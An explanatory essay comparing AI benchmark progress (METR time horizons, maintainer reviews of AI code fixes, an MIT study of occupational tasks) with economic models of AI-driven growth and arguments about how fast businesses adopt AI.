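Even allowing for all these faults, progress on software tasks has been rapid. On METR's current tasks, the 50% horizon rose about 90-fold, from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the first figure were half the true value and the second were twice it, the rise would still be about 23-fold. When horizons double every four months, a fault that cuts one model's horizon by 40% is equivalent to only about three months of progress.

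Exact figures are less reliable. The data cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 7 hours or 12, and they give only a rough doubling time. METR's note on the limits of time horizons still supports the long-run trend but describes speculation about horizons of months or years as unsafe, because reasonable extrapolations give very different answers.

### What the tests leave out

Code that passes a test may still be unfit to use. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had adopted and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results to account for the reviewers' strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would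 have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some rejected fixes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not regard these rejections as showing a fixed limit on what AI can do, because each AI system had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

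Benchmarks also supply the context that a worker would have to find. METR's tasks are self-contained, and none requires the AI to consult a person. An employee may need to find out why a customer rejected the last version, or notice halfway through that the manager now wants something else.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how a writer at Epoch AI ran into several of these difficulties when trying to hand over three parts of the job. Anthropic's Claude Code built a working website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, but many of the site's predictions were far from those of the real model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that the writer preferred to start again.

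Moving a finished article into publishing software, which takes the writer about two hours, went worse. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers. In a test, that mistake would have lowered the score by one mark. The trial involved one person, who spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task with the AI systems of early 2026, so it illustrates how AI fails at work but is weaker evidence of how often it fails now.

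### Reliability

A 50% horizon is useful for comparing AI systems, but few employers would hand over work that fails half the time. METR's curve gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, an essay on what METR's trend could mean for growth, gives METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. These imply a *k* of about 0.83. The same curve gives horizons of about 10 minutes at 90% success and just over one minute at 98%.

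The 98% figure is only an illustration, because the curve fits very easy tasks poorly. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero. Yet METR says that some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

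A longer job also leaves more chances for error. Suppose a job has ten steps, an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. To reach 95% for the whole job, the system would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Checking and retrying can recover much of the loss. In the table, the AI gets one retry after each error the checker finds, and the retry has the same 95% chance of success per step.

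| Arrangement | Chance that the whole job is right | Steps the AI performs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 60% | 10 |
| Perfect check at the end, then redo the whole job | 84% | 14 |
| Check after each step that finds 80% of errors | 89% | 10.4 |
| Perfect check after each step | 97.5% | 10.5 |

An AI can usually repeat a step easily, but checking the result may be harder. If a person needs 30 minutes to do each step and 10 minutes to check it, a ten-step job takes 300 minutes by hand, while ten checks take 100 minutes. But the only way to verify some work is to do it again. Each check then takes 30 minutes, so handing over the job saves no time.

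Retrying helps only if the AI fails by chance. If it fails because nobody told it which currency the client uses, it will probably make the same mistake again, and the chance of success stays near 60%. METR also points out that a better AI system may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways, so halving the number of interventions doesn't halve the work of supervising it.

### Studies of realistic work

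*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the broadest test of AI on ordinary work so far. It tested 41 AI models on tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. It included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Workers with relevant experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits.

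The March 2026 version of the paper by Mertens and colleagues covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, and the July revision expanded this to 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. In the revision, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% matched an average worker, and 27% were better. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, AI would complete most of the tasks to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

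GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, compares AI output with work by experts in 44 US occupations. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, although the economic effects of AI were still small. Because parity is an average, an AI system could match the experts overall and still produce some work that nobody could use.

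The AI had different work to do, which explains much of the contrast with METR's code reviews and Epoch AI's trial. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into each prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. The AI did not have to find a file, operate software or talk to a colleague. The AI's success rate was 69% for occupations in installation, maintenance and repair, compared with 50% for legal work, but the study includes only tasks that a language model can help with, so it leaves out purely physical repairs. The standards also differ, since an answer that is just good enough for a manager might not satisfy a maintainer who will have to work with the code for years.

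In the MIT results, errors don't accumulate as they do in the ten-step example. On the fitted curve, AI succeeds on about 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task were a chain of ten independent one-hour tasks, AI would complete it only about 1% of the time. One possible reason for the small drop is that success depends on whether the AI understands what the task requires, not on how long the task would take a person. Another is that a rater who sees only a short written answer has little chance of finding the mistakes that a full ten-hour project would contain.

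METR found that success falls much more steeply as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, making the task ten times as long would lower that rate to about 34% on METR's data but only to about 53% on the MIT data. Mertens and colleagues tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own time estimates could explain the difference, and concluded that neither was likely to. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's software problems usually have definite right answers. Because the MIT curve is so flat, employers can do little to make the AI reliable by giving it shorter tasks. Even the best models in the MIT study reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

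### Whether messy work lowers the level or the rate of growth

Researchers broadly agree that AI performs worse on messy work than on clean tests, but they disagree about whether it also improves more slowly on messy work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* proposes that messiness may divide the length of task AI can handle by a constant. If that length doubles every six months on benchmarks and is always a quarter as long in real work, AI at work stays one year behind the benchmarks. But if the length doubles only once a year in real work, the ratio between the two lengths doubles every year and is 16 times larger after four years.

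Computer use offers some evidence that AI's lag on some kinds of work is a fixed delay. METR found that time horizons for visual computer tasks, in which AI has to read a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. According to Epoch AI, both grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, computer use trails software by about two and a half to three and a half years. However, these are benchmark tasks, so they don't measure how fast AI improves at work with unclear goals.

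In the MIT study, success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, while the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, so a small rise at every length greatly extended the length at which AI reached, say, 60%. This makes the doubling time easy to misread as evidence of faster growth on realistic work. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the rise in success rates, and a doubling time from their study is not directly comparable with one from METR's.

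Those who expect AI to improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks have a plausible explanation. AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can grade, so scores on such tasks may rise faster than the models' ability to do other tasks. Some of the evidence already described fits this explanation. WeirdML, which uses unusual test conditions, showed no acceleration, and Naam found no clear improvement on OpenAI's internal research tasks in the first half of 2026.

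METR's maintainer study is one of the few to compare both the level and the growth of maintainer acceptance and automatic scores on the same code. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7, which is strong evidence that acceptance is lower. Acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the evidence for this is weaker, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

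Measuring in percentage points can also make growth rates look different when they are the same. A rise from 50% to 62% is the same gain in log-odds as a rise from 20% to 29%, so a lower score may gain fewer points even when the underlying ability improves equally fast. It is therefore well established that the score is lower for this kind of code, but not that growth is slower. Repeating the review with newer models would help settle the question, because the most recent model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

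## How economic models turn capability into growth

Economists and AI executives can agree about how well AI does on a test and still disagree about growth by a factor of a hundred. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Faster, Please!, *AI's phony war?*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei says AI could raise economic growth from about 2% a year to 10–15% (Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). The gap depends mostly on how much of the economy's work AI takes over, how much it saves on that work, and how much the work left to people limits the rest of the economy.

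### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates a saving on one task to the productivity of the whole economy:

gain in TFP ≈ the task's share of output × the cost saving

By Hulten's theorem, if bookkeeping accounts for 5% of output and AI makes it 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. The theorem holds for small changes in an efficient economy. It is useful because economists can estimate the gain without modeling how bookkeeping interacts with the rest of the economy.

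Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's work, by value, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years. The automated tasks would then account for 4.6% of output. He also assumes that automation cuts the labour costs of these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half their cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

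AI therefore raises TFP by about 0.66% over the whole ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27% used tasks that AI learns easily.

These inputs all date from around the time of GPT-4 or earlier. In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 classified which tasks a language model could help with. The 27% is the average of two early experiments, one in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and another in which an AI assistant made customer support workers 14% more productive. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models.

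That last input is the easiest to challenge. If firms found it profitable to use AI on all of the exposed tasks, the affected share would be 20% and the gain would be 0.20 × 0.144, or about 2.9% over ten years. Doubling the saving as well would raise the gain to 5.8%, which is still less than 0.6 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024 with different inputs for the same kind of calculation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put Aghion and Bunel's result at 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's highest estimates are about 1.3. AI would have to cut the cost of tasks worth 30% of output by about 23% to add 0.7 points a year for a decade, and by about 43% to add 1.3. Savings of either size would be large but would not require human-level AI.

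Critics also object that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on research, which the essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues is the most important channel. The essay argues that AI could double productivity growth just by making research in more fields depend on computing power. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, doubling that rate for ten years would leave it about 10% higher than it would otherwise be, roughly 15 times Acemoglu's total of 0.66%. The essay presents this as a possibility, not an estimate, but if AI does change the pace of research, Acemoglu's figure is a poor guide to its effect on productivity.

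### Bottleneck tasks

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when some tasks get far cheaper, because the effect then depends on how well cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5 and one task becomes 1% cheaper than the others, people use only about 0.5% more of it relative to the others. If it becomes ten times cheaper, they use about three times as much, so they spend about a third as much on it. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links".

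Suppose the economy has two equally important groups of tasks, which produce amounts *A* and *B*. Total output is:

*Y* = (½*A*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*B*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

At *σ* = 0.5 this simplifies to:

*Y* = 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*)

If *A* and *B* both start at 1, output is 1. Making the first group ten times more productive raises output to 20/11, or about 1.8 times its starting level. Making it infinitely productive only doubles output. Amdahl's law uses the same arithmetic for partly automated research. At *σ* = 1, a tenfold improvement in the first group would raise output 3.2-fold, and further improvements would raise it without limit.

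The calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If workers from the first group can move to the second and do equally well there, the tenfold improvement raises output 2.3-fold and the infinite one raises it fourfold. Retraining therefore affects how much the economy gains from AI, as well as who loses work.

Jones and Tonetti generalise the infinite case. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI makes infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

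(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

The software row is the most relevant to the benchmark record because AI has beaten forecasts most often in programming. Even infinitely productive software would add only 2% to GDP at *σ* = 0.5, unless better software helped to automate other work.

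The table also shows that the GDP gain depends heavily on *σ*, whose value nobody knows well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which they support with evidence on how easily capital replaces labour. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. If the people and machines released from that work were equally productive elsewhere, the gain would be almost 80%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and acknowledges that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

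Consumers' tastes also affect growth. Coey (2025) considers an economy that produces only houses and code, where AI improves only the code. If people insist on a fixed ratio of houses to code, growth stalls because housing absorbs all the workers. If they will accept more code in place of houses, workers may end up in either industry, depending on what people want.

When *σ* is below 1, widening the range of tasks AI can do often raises output more than making AI better at the tasks it already does. At *σ* = 0.5, if no workers switch tasks, making a third of the economy ten times more productive raises output by 43%. Making that third infinitely productive raises output by only 50%, while making half of the economy ten times more productive raises it by 82%. A forecaster could therefore badly underestimate AI's mathematics scores and still forecast GDP almost as accurately, but underestimating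 how soon robots will be able to wire a house would be a serious mistake.

### How growth could explode

Models of explosive growth remove the last bottleneck. Suppose machines can do every task, so that output depends only on how many machines there are and how productive they are. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that the capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output. Each unit of capital then produces 0.4 units of output a year, and growth is:

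0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03

Growth is only 3% a year in this case, but it rises to 11% if machines become twice as productive and to 27% if they become four times as productive. Today, investment without more workers brings smaller and smaller gains because an extra machine usually needs someone to operate it. Full automation removes that limit because extra machines no longer need operators.

If machines do research as well as production, the economy can spend part of its output on making them more productive. Better machines then raise output, which funds more research. Jones and Tonetti cite papers showing how automating both production and research could lead to explosive growth, including work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

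Falling research productivity is a serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites a finding that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That means increasing research effort by about 5.5% a year, which is hard to sustain if it depends on the number of researchers. If machines do the research, effort can grow as fast as the economy. A research budget that stays at the same share of output doubles in under seven years at 11% growth, compared with 35 years at today's 2%. Falling productivity therefore makes it hard for research alone to start explosive growth, but it is a much weaker objection once automation has raised growth in other ways.

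In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also argues from history that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and that economies catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories and train workers that quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the richest economies, because countries that are catching up can copy existing technology. Besiroglu's opponent in the debate warns that a model's simplifications may stop being harmless when economists apply it far outside the conditions it was designed for.

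### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to produce both slow and explosive growth. They first estimate how automation contributed to past growth, and find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their total factor productivity (TFP) growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines rather than from improving the machines that firms already had.

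These estimates depend on knowing when firms automated each task. Jones and Tonetti got the dates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". They also label the March 2026 version of their paper preliminary.

In their cautious simulation, the gap between machines and people continues to grow at its historical rate of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had not sped up. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which widens the gap by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is impossible, so this means only that growth speeds up until the model no longer makes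 sense.)

If machines can never do some of the tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the cautious simulation, whether those tasks exist makes almost no difference to growth for the next 75 years. So even if we knew for certain that AI would one day do every task, we still wouldn't know whether growth would speed up this decade.

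The cautious result is closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through research and investment. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. They get 0.95 for the cautious simulation and 2.06 for the fast one. When Φ is below 1 and the population grows at rate *n*, growth eventually settles at:

Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

With Φ = 0.95 and the population growing by 1% a year, growth reaches 19% a year, but only in the very long run. A slightly higher Φ would remove the limit on growth.

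The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its early dates are probably too soon. Its growth figure for 2040 has also changed between versions. The March version has 9.6%, while Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13%. The blogger expects at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

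In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model contains little specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion on every task, while real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. As other tasks get cheaper, the remaining ones take up a larger share of spending, so the reward for automating them grows. This is probably his best criticism, although a large reward does not make a task easy to automate.

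He also points out that the model treats all ideas alike, so AI research in the model cannot speed up separately from research on, say, crops or batteries. He doubts that decades of past data can show how productive research will be once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", which companies could multiply by investing in AI. They would help most if they could do the tasks that currently need people. For example, a million digital programmers would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

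### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, try to make the assumptions comparable. Their paper, which Anthropic's institute published in September 2026, gives three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 but doesn't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work, by pay, that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
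| How often people or firms use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The first step is again Hulten's theorem. In the substantial scenario, AI does or assists with 12% of the work and reduces its cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to 36%. Workers receive 60% of national income, so the gain in TFP is:

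0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032

The exact solution, which allows for bottlenecks, is 2.9%. Bottlenecks make little difference here because the changes are still fairly small.

GDP rises by 8.3%, far more than TFP does, because firms also buy more capital, such as chips and data centres. The paper assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. That charge rises by 4.6% in this scenario, so the capital stock grows by about 14%, which accounts for well over half of the GDP gain. The paper acknowledges that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this, but argues that companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it within a year or two. If shortages of chips, power or permits limit this investment, GDP will rise by less, even if AI is just as capable.

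In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and annual growth reaches 15%. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because those workers do the tasks that have become the bottleneck.

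Research adds little to growth in the paper's model. The paper assumes that research spending stays the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a 32% larger economy spends 32% more on research. Ideas build up slowly, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. However, the model excludes the strongest feedback by assumption, because research in it never makes AI better at automating work. The paper includes any gains from AI improving itself in the cost savings it assumes at the start, and describes its estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

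The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will become, how widely people will use it and how much it will save. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario. The public therefore seems to expect a much larger economic effect than Acemoglu does, though respondents were guessing at the inputs and may never have thought about GDP.

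### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Economists Moll and Imas accept that AI capability is already exploding, but think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

They advise considering how much richer the economy will be before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average about 6% over the next ten for the economy to double within 15.

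Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, but they think several conditions would all have to hold. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap, and companies would need buyers for the extra output. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to cause no serious economic damage. AI would also have to automate research and make technology advance explosively.

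The condition about spending follows from a low elasticity of substitution. If AI cuts the price of a product to a tenth and people spend a third as much on it, the industry that makes it shrinks as a share of GDP, even though it is improving fastest. More of the economy then consists of work such as caring for people or repairing buildings, where AI may do little.

The condition about buyers is more disputed. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the author Martin Ford, who argues that mass production must decline once automation takes away the wages that people use to buy its products. The money goes to the owners of the machines instead, but they may not spend or invest it fast enough. Korinek and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, so even their extreme scenario is optimistic in this respect.

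Double-digit growth may not require AI to transform research across the economy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% even though the extra research adds almost nothing. That growth would be temporary, because the model covers only cognitive work, about 62% of the total, and growth must slow once AI does most of it. A brief period of double-digit growth therefore doesn't require all the conditions Moll and Imas suggest, though decades of it probably would.

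Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year up to 2033. The bet tests only part of their claim, because they would win it even if growth reached 12%.

GDP may also leave out some of what AI achieves. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's view that AI's effects on growth will stay small for years, and suggests that faster progress against cancer or Alzheimer's disease could be worth more than the extra output.

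### Whether old data make the models too cautious

Acemoglu's result depends on old capability data, but this affects some inputs more than others. Korinek and colleagues use trials up to 2026 and put the current saving at between 26% and 36% each time someone uses AI. Acemoglu's figure of 27% of labour costs is at the low end of that range, so four years of better AI have not made it obsolete. His estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of work looks much weaker. Replacing it with 20% would more than quadruple his result without changing the method.

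However, bottlenecks would still count against a forecast of explosive growth even with better data. The conclusion that infinitely productive software adds about 2% to GDP depends on software's share of the economy and on *σ*, not on how well GPT-4 could program.

Jones and Tonetti's forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is more vulnerable because it assumes that machines keep improving at their historical rate. The same model gives explosive growth when machines improve as fast as computers have. If AI is now raising productivity at that speed across many kinds of work, the 2.5% forecast is wrong, and bottlenecks will only delay the acceleration. Evidence of faster progress on programming and mathematics alone does not show that AI is having such a broad effect.

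The lack of visible growth so far doesn't settle the disagreement either. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for about 10% of that, or 1.4% of all work. By Hulten's theorem, this would have raised total factor productivity by about 0.3% in total since 2024. Statisticians could hardly detect a gain that small. All three of Anthropic's scenarios start from this same low level of use, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

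The extreme scenario requires wide use of AI as well as capability. If AI could affect half of all work and save 55% each time it was used, but people used it only 10% of the time, TFP would rise by about 2.4%. At 60% use, the same formula gives about 14%.

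## Why use at work lags behind what AI can do

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could affect. Many economists expect this kind of gap to last. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and asked them to explain their forecasts in writing (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Most thought AI would become much more capable by 2030 but that economic growth would stay close to its recent rate. Their most common reason was that new technology spreads late and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which they said took decades to raise measured productivity.

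A language model sorted the answers into themes, with some human checking, so the ranking of reasons is approximate. When economists cite the same few historical cases, their answers aren't independent evidence. The answers are more useful for explaining how the delay happens than for predicting how long it will last.

### What holds firms back

AI that speeds up one step of a job saves little time if the other steps stay the same. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim. An employee spends two hours writing an assessment, and the file spends most of the remaining time waiting for approval. If AI writes the assessment in five minutes, the customer still waits almost ten days. To settle claims faster, the insurer has to change who may approve what, which means changing people's jobs.

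Firms also have to put their records in a form AI can use and teach employees what it does well. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, summarises case studies from the information industry, healthcare, finance and electricity supply. Companies in all four were trying to cut costs with AI, but they often ran into regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs, and some projects had disappointed so far. Job advertisements suggest that investment in skills is uneven. In May 2026, 31% of advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

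Liability slows adoption even where AI works well, and better AI does little to remove this barrier. A hospital that lets AI read scans may still have to answer for a missed tumour. It can have a doctor check every scan, which uses up much of the saving, or it can persuade regulators and insurers that the check is unnecessary, which takes years of evidence. One economist in the Chicago survey expected regulation, or a preference for human workers, to keep a significant share of the population in work in 2050. This economist thought that even after rapid AI progress, society would choose to keep some people in medicine, politics and parts of teaching.

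Managers' uncertainty can also delay adoption, and fast progress may lengthen the delay. Suppose a firm could spend $1 million connecting AI to its systems and save $400,000 a year. If next year's tools will cut the cost to $500,000, waiting a year loses $400,000 in savings but avoids $500,000 in costs. The manager is right to wait, and may face the same choice again a year later. A superforecaster in the survey expected delays because many business leaders would lack the imagination to use AI well, and thought firms would need to replace them.

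### Electrification

Factory electrification is the standard example of a long delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Yet according to the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. At first, many owners who switched to electricity only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked.

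The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order production required, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and equipment, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money. Productivity in American manufacturing grew rapidly only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

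Giving employees a chatbot and leaving their jobs unchanged resembles putting an electric motor where the steam engine used to be. The history of electrification is good evidence that a delay is likely, but this one may not last 40 years, because factory owners spent much of that time waiting for old buildings and machines to wear out. An insurer can change its approval rules without rebuilding its offices. Personal computers are a closer parallel, since they also changed office work. Economists have found that large investments in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions.

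### The productivity J-curve

Some economists in the survey expected AI to make productivity look worse before it looks better. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees have created something valuable, but national accounts generally don't count a better way of working as an investment. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates that year's improvement because part of the rise is a return on the previous year's work. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

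One economist's forecast suggests that the J-curve would have only a small effect on national statistics, too small to hide a productivity boom. Total factor productivity (TFP) has historically grown about 0.45 times as fast as labour productivity. To allow for the J-curve, the economist lowered this ratio to 0.4 for the years to 2030 and raised it to 0.5 by 2050. If labour productivity grows by 2% a year, the adjustment lowers measured TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points at first and raises it by 0.1 points later.

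The J-curve is also hard to test early, because productivity dips at first whether or not the investment eventually pays off. Weak productivity figures therefore aren't evidence that gains are on the way. Larger gains at the firms that reorganised first would be better evidence.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because it depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change.

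The strongest form of their argument is about what happens after AI has a capability, so it holds even if every forecast of rapid progress is right, and high benchmark scores can't refute it. A hospital still has to find out whether a system works on its own patients, and courts have to decide who pays when it fails. More intelligence does little to shorten a two-year trial. In risky work, caution also slows product development, because companies learn what goes wrong mainly by watching people use their products.

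The argument is weaker where new firms can replace old ones. A start-up that designs its work around AI from the beginning has nothing to reorganise, and can take customers from a competitor that is still debating its approval rules. Hospitals and banks need licences, so new firms can't enter those industries as easily as software or advertising. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine, diffusion could be much faster in other industries.

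### The case for faster diffusion

People who expect AI to spread faster than electricity point out that it needs little new equipment, since most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Customers also receive improved models without installing anything, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy one. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay for access to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moves to the newest one within two months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*.

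AI can also help with its own installation, which an electric motor could not. It can write the code that connects it to an old database, organize records and answer employees' questions about how to use it. This lowers the cost of preparing data and training staff, but it does much less about liability or managers who don't want to give up control.

Epoch AI found that ChatGPT spread faster than the trend in household technologies would predict. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, and Epoch AI's trend estimate for reaching 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. Extending these trends to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Epoch AI estimated that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of its market and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Just under two years after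 ChatGPT's launch, 10% of Americans used it weekly, and about six months later 30% did.

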